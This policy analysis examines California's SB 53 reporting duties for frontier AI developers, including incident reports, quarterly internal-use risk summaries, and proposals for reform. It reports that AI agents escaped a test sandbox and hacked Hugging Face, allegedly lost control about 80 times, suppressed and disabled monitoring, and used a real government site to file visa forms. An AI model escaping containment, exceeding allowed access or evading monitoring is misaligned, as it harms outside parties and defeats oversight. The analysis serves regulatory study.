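| A company loses control of a model, causing injury | 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| A model deceives its developer | 2 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | Hidden |

If the office publishes the true numbers, readers can match the loss of control to the injury in the news, which happened at company A. They may also be able to identify the company where the theft happened. Three of the six companies let anyone download their weights, so a thief would have no reason to steal them. That leaves A, B and C. Company A has told investors that the injury was its only critical incident. The managers of company C know that nobody stole their weights, so they can work out that the theft happened at B.

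Hiding the ones and twos doesn't protect B. Anyone who knows the rule can tell that each hidden cell is at least 1 and that there must have been a theft, so C's managers can reason exactly as before. They can also work out that two of the hidden numbers are 1 and the third is 2, because the three add up to 4.

The office can protect B by hiding the zero as well. Nineteen different sets of numbers would then fit the table, including some with no theft. But the table would show only the total, and if the minimum is five, the office would have to hide that too, leaving the table empty.

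Suppose a table of data breaches shows 40 in health care, 25 in finance and 3 in education, with a total of 68. If the authority hides only the 3, readers can work it out by subtracting the other two numbers from the total. The authority has to hide a second number too, a practice statisticians call complementary suppression, so readers lose a figure that was harmless by itself.

A minimum cell size is a crude guide to the risk of identification, because that risk also depends on how many organisations could have filed the report and what outsiders already know. ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026), from Guernsey's data protection authority, states that 4 of 49 breach reports were high-risk. Guernsey has so many organisations that this count alone doesn't identify any of them. ENISA likewise published a single near miss among telecom operators in more than 25 countries.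 If only six AI companies were reporting, the sources of four incidents would be much harder to disguise.

Authorities also set minimum sizes for reliability, not just secrecy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) leaves a state's data on children out of one public survey file if the state has fewer than 75 complete interviews, because it can't calculate reliable estimates from so few. California's figure of four would be an accurate count of the incidents reviewed, but a poor basis for judging a trend.

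### Ways to publish more

The office could cover a longer period. If every year resembled 2027, each kind of incident that occurred that year would have a count of at least five after five years, and the office could publish the breakdown. But readers would not learn about a theft from 2027 until 2032. The periods must not overlap, because if they did, anyone could subtract one cumulative table from the next to find the latest year's figures.

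Broader categories would not help in this example, because four incidents cannot reach a minimum of five however they are grouped. They also remove useful information. If the office combined the theft with the loss of control, readers could not tell whether companies needed better protection against thieves or better control of their own models.

Ranges can hide the size of an incident. In 2019 the OAIC listed one breach as affecting "10,000,001 or more" people worldwide, according to *Report reveals more mega breaches affecting Aussies*. The design company Canva had disclosed a breach of about 139 million users in the same quarter. Readers could guess that the two were the same breach, but they could not use the OAIC's table to confirm Canva's figure or to learn how far above ten million the total was.

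Delaying publication can reduce the damage if readers identify a company, although it does not make identification harder. Once B has fixed the weakness that let the thief in, a description of that weakness is less useful to other thieves. A year or two would often be long enough for such a fix, though a lawsuit could remain sensitive for longer.

Vetted researchers could also see the full reports if they agreed to keep them confidential, much as ORX lets member banks see one another's anonymised losses. They could then check the office's classifications and publish their conclusions without disclosing the underlying cases. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but has no similar provision for researchers.

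With so few incidents, a written account would probably be more useful than a table. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with excerpts from reports and the lessons to draw from them. California could describe how a model got around its developer's monitoring and what the developer changed afterwards. Other companies could act on that, but they would learn very little from a 2 in a table. The office might need the developer's help to remove identifying details, and some cases would be too distinctive to describe.

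### Whether secrecy leads to better reports

American aviation history offers some evidence for confidentiality. According to NASA, a United Airlines crew had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the information only within the company. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the FAA then asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA had no power to punish anyone. Reports grew from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023.

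Confidentiality can't fully explain why people report, because reporters also get limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes crews as willing to share their experience when they have "assurances of protection", which could mean confidentiality or immunity. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, claims that pilots disclose more when their reports aren't tied to enforcement, but does not test this.

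There is also some evidence that public scrutiny helps. *Declaration of Independence* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reported early indications that National Transportation Safety Board investigations were helping to reduce the risk of mid-air collisions quickly. The board expected its investigations to complement the confidential data that airlines and government were already pooling. Similarly, in the stapler case, the FDA had held thousands of summary reports for years but tightened its rules only after journalists began asking about them.

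Aviation keeps some reports confidential and investigates others openly, depending largely on the outcome. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB, which investigates openly, instead of processing them itself. If California followed aviation's example, it would make public any incident in which someone died or was injured, and keep confidential those in which an AI model deceived its developer but nobody was harmed. SB 53 keeps reports of both kinds of incident confidential.

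The Legislature's reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is persuasive during the incident, but less so a year later. Developers also need a promise of secrecy less than pilots do, because the law requires developers to report, and a large developer that doesn't faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

However, a penalty can't make a developer write a candid report. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. But the account of what happened need only be "a short and plain statement", so a developer that fears publicity can leave out most of the detail. The developer is also the first to judge whether a deceptive model has "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and so whether it has anything to report. Confidentiality probably matters most in these borderline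 cases, because outsiders are unlikely to find out about an incident that hurt nobody if the company doesn't report it.

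## Periodic risk summaries from frontier AI developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to send the Office of Emergency Services scheduled summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the state could learn from these summaries about dangers that outsiders have had no chance to notice. The state's yearly AI statistics will cover critical safety incidents and warnings from employees, but not these summaries.

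### What the summary has to contain

The law sets out this duty in one sentence, which leaves most decisions to the developer. The company must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, but the sentence doesn't require it to make one. That obligation comes indirectly from another provision, which requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. But the company writes the framework itself. If its framework provides for one assessment of internal use a year, the law doesn't specify what the company should send in the other three quarters.

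The law doesn't define "internal use" either. The term presumably covers a company's staff using a model to write code or do research. It less clearly covers testing, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately. A company could argue that a safety test is part of development and leave it out of its summaries. That would be a serious omission, since agents have escaped during tests.

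The developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The law doesn't require the office's approval or set a maximum interval, whereas European drug regulators set the dates for medicine safety reports and can request more frequent ones. The law also doesn't set a data lock point, so two summaries submitted on the same day may cover different months.

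The law also does not specify what a summary must contain. A company could apparently comply by writing that it had assessed the risk from internal use and judged it to be low. It would not have to name the models or report how many copies it ran or how many times something went wrong. A summary can be vague without being false, so a vague one would not necessarily violate the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

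The California Legislature was more specific about SB 53's other reports, including the "transparency report" that developers publish when they release a model.

| | Incident report | Internal-use summary | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is due | After a critical safety incident | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model |
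| Who must file | All frontier developers | Large ones only | All, with more detail from large ones |
| Required contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | None listed | Uses and restrictions; from large developers, also risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Must the state review it? | Yes | The law doesn't say | The law doesn't say |
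| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised statistics | Nothing | The report, with any redactions |

Even the published reports have few standards to meet. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill simply required developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

A company does not need a transparency report for a model it never releases. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release, so the internal-use summary may be the only scheduled report about that model. The office has no express duty to read the summary, and it must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but that permission does not cover the summaries.

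The number of developers that have filed summaries or incident reports does not appear to be public. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated note for company lawyers, said the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out interim contact details.

### Which incidents need an urgent report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer may amend its first report when it learns more, but does not have to.

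The law doesn't define "discover". Suppose an engineer notices strange entries in a log on 1 June, and investigators work out on 20 June that a model had deceived them. The report is due on 16 June if discovery means noticing the first sign, or on 5 July if it means understanding what happened. NHTSA avoids some of this uncertainty by counting even an unverified press story as notice of a crash.

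The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar, which advocates of tighter regulation want the state to lower.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, any changes needed to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

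### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself.) Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find material to help with the test.

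Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report any of this. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the only remaining ground for reporting was deception of the developer, which has to meet several conditions at once. The table draws mainly on their analysis.

| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may have used every available means without trying to hide it |
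| It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was about hacking in a closed environment, not attacking a real company | The test did ask for hacking |
| The incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real attack without human instructions | The damage was far from 50 deaths or $1 billion |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. Their reading is defensible, but others are possible. The law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes mass harm from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. One could argue that a successful attack on a real company demonstrates more of that risk than anyone had established before.

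A developer has to settle this argument before it knows whether to file. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are meant to provide the information needed for such a judgement. An employer can report an amputation to OSHA without first deciding whether it shows that the factory has become more dangerous.

A mandatory report would not have been faster than OpenAI's own disclosure. If OpenAI discovered the breach on the day it disclosed it, the report would have been due on 5 August, 15 days after the public learned of it. The report would also have needed little detail. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment and how long the company took to notice. They also ask whether similar incidents had happened before, which a periodic summary is well suited to answer.

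### What a scheduled summary could have shown

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. In another alleged incident, in June, OpenAI models gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites.

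No court has ruled on these claims, and the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Even so, a regulator would interpret one escape differently if it knew about dozens of others. A single escape could result from one badly built test environment, but dozens suggest that the company's usual precautions are not good enough, or that it runs so many tests that rare failures happen regularly. Either explanation would matter to the state, and an individual report on Hugging Face would not have prompted it to consider them.

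If OpenAI had sent summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the June summary could have described earlier escapes before the July attack happened, and the attack itself would have been reported at the end of September. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of agents escaping before the attack. A duty to count escapes might have forced managers to take the signs seriously if OpenAI was ignoring them, but the summary would still have left out any that OpenAI missed.

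Smaller failures suit a periodic report even better. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

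Twenty unfinished forms hardly justify twenty urgent reports. But a mistake made in May and repeated in August suggests that nobody noticed it or that the fix didn't work. A quarterly table of unintended actions would have made the repetition easy to see, if Anthropic had detected the first cases in time.

SB 53 doesn't guarantee any of this, because it requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of incidents. A company could consider its 80 escapes, conclude that none was likely to lead to a catastrophe, and report only that conclusion. Drug makers have less freedom, because their periodic reports must include tables of cases as well as the company's argument.

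### Why the number of escapes isn't enough

Eighty escapes would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if there were 80,000 test runs, but 1 in 100,000 if there were 8 million. The complaint doesn't give the number of runs, and SB 53 doesn't require it.

The developer also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", so he evidently counted 700 agents as one incident. Banks similarly combine losses that share a root cause. Another developer might count each agent separately, which would make its total look far worse.

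An AI product can cause under-reporting by interfering with monitoring, whereas a migraine tablet can't stop a doctor from reporting a liver injury. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that disables monitoring can keep its own escape out of the incident count.

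A developer could measure this by staging escapes and checking how many its monitoring catches. For example, it might stage 20 escapes every quarter.

| Quarter | Real test runs | Escapes found | Found per 100,000 runs | Staged escapes caught | Estimated true rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 200,000 | 4 | 2.0 | 16 of 20 | 2.5 |
| April–June | 400,000 | 8 | 2.0 | 16 of 20 | 2.5 |
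| July–September | 600,000 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 of 20 | 5.0 |

The company estimates the true rate by dividing the rate it found by the share of staged escapes it caught. In the third quarter, the estimated true rate doubles even though the rate it found falls by a quarter, because its monitoring now catches 30 per cent of staged escapes instead of 80.

The estimate is rough because nine real escapes and 20 staged ones are small numbers, and because real escapes may be harder to detect than the ones the company thought to stage. A regulator would still learn more from this table than from the number of escapes alone, and would not need to know how any of the escapes worked.

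### Public counts of AI incidents

Public databases can't show the rate of AI incidents relative to use. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. The database doesn't measure use, so readers can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who counts them. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 incidents a month in 2025. A separate OECD monitor recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month. Such a large difference must come mostly from how the two projects find and define incidents.

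These counts include misuse, unintended outputs and operational failures that have become at least partly public. Failures inside a company's test environment rarely become public. GovAI says the public learned of the recent escapes only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators. Even a perfect database of public incidents would therefore be a poor substitute for the developers' own records.

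### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. Because the wording is the same, companies don't have to sort each event three times. But if California's officials were right about Hugging Face, the other two laws would not have required a report either, so they add little protection against this gap.

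GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, though the European rules don't require an independent investigation. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows regulators to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore learn about an American company from EU regulators.

American federal officials have begun setting up their own system. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during training.

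SB 53 lets California accept federal reporting in place of its own, but this option appears to apply only to incident reports. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in a different section of the law, so California would still receive them.

### The cost of reporting, and the temptation not to look

The case for light requirements is partly about cost and partly about how little anyone knows. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies decide how to manage the risks while requiring them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can later use to write better rules.

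According to Arnold and Llerena, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has argued that reporting quarterly rather than at each release saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. Arnold and Llerena think developers could report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, through a slower route so that staff can deal with the problem first.

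But a reporting duty that applies only when a company has assessed its risks can discourage it from assessing them. A developer that makes twelve careful assessments a year and finds ten problems has to send the state a long and worrying report. If another developer makes a single superficial assessment and finds no problems, it can send a paragraph. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for assessments, so that a company can't shorten its report by looking less carefully.

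The cost of a useful summary seems modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The company would have to log its test runs and escapes, but it needs most of those records anyway to investigate what went wrong. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from the summaries, which answers the strongest objection about cost.

### Secrecy

If summaries were public, an attacker could use a detailed account of weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed yet. Confidentiality could also make companies more candid, but it doesn't protect them from enforcement, whereas NASA's system largely protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Bonta's complaint cites the number of escapes that OpenAI reported to his office, and other developers may conclude that they should write as little as possible.

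Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but object to state laws that stop agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use. Such information may matter most to national security, which is mainly the federal government's responsibility, and they say it is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They also note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach because the basic facts were public.

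SB 53's redaction rules offer a possible compromise. A developer can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from a transparency report it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could ask for a public version of each internal-use summary on the same terms. The numbers of test runs and escapes would seldom help an attacker, though a company might argue that competitors could learn about its research from the number of runs.

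### Whether anyone can use the summaries

California's emergency office is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes than for evaluating AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that states often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions. Collecting more assessments from developers won't help much if nobody at the office can judge them. The office does seem to be hiring, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

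The capacity problem is also a reason to standardise the summaries. A small team would struggle to compare free-form essays from several companies every quarter, but it could compare five or six figures from each and ask about any that had changed. The office can't easily require those figures today, because the only regulations SB 53 expressly allows it to write are those accepting a federal reporting system in place of California's.

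Outside auditors could do some of the work. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One law concerns independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other concerns a register of AI auditors. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

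### What California may change

Newsom also ordered a report on how to strengthen the state's AI laws. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Its best-known proposal would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. After each shutdown, the emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance. Several other proposals concern reporting.

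| Subject | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Mostly those that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm | Also losses of control such as the Hugging Face breach |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Computing power used to automate AI development | No duty to disclose it | Developers must disclose it |
| Outside checks | Developers describe how they use third parties | Licensed organisations make ongoing assessments and send the state unredacted findings |

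The wider definition would deal with the clearest failure of the present law. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the 85-page document uses the Hugging Face breach as an example of what companies should have to disclose.

With a wider definition and a 48-hour deadline, however, a developer that loses control of agents 80 times a year would file a report every four or five days, and many would be about minor failures. NHTSA's original one-day deadline for severe crashes drew complaints about inaccurate first reports. California could keep the 48-hour deadline for escapes that reach outside systems or that the developer can't stop, and have developers list the others in the quarterly summary.

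The figure for computing power would be the closest thing to a measure of exposure in California's system, but it would be crude, like estimating the number of patients from the tonnage of a drug. A company could use the same computing power for a few large experiments or many small ones, and the chance of an escape might differ greatly between them. Still, if incidents doubled while computing power stayed the same, the office would have good reason to ask why.

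The auditors' findings could be even more useful for checking the summaries, because they would give the office a second account of the same models. The office could look for contradictions between the two, as researchers do when they compare a platform's report with its individual decisions. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that auditors depend less on the companies they assess.

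The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting", Jefferson Public Radio reports. The proposals the state has publicised focus on incidents, audits and shutdowns, and barely cover the quarterly summaries. If lawmakers change only the incident rules, the office will receive more individual accounts but will have to work out the trend itself. A short addition to the statute could require each summary to give the period it covers, the number of test runs and the number of escapes.
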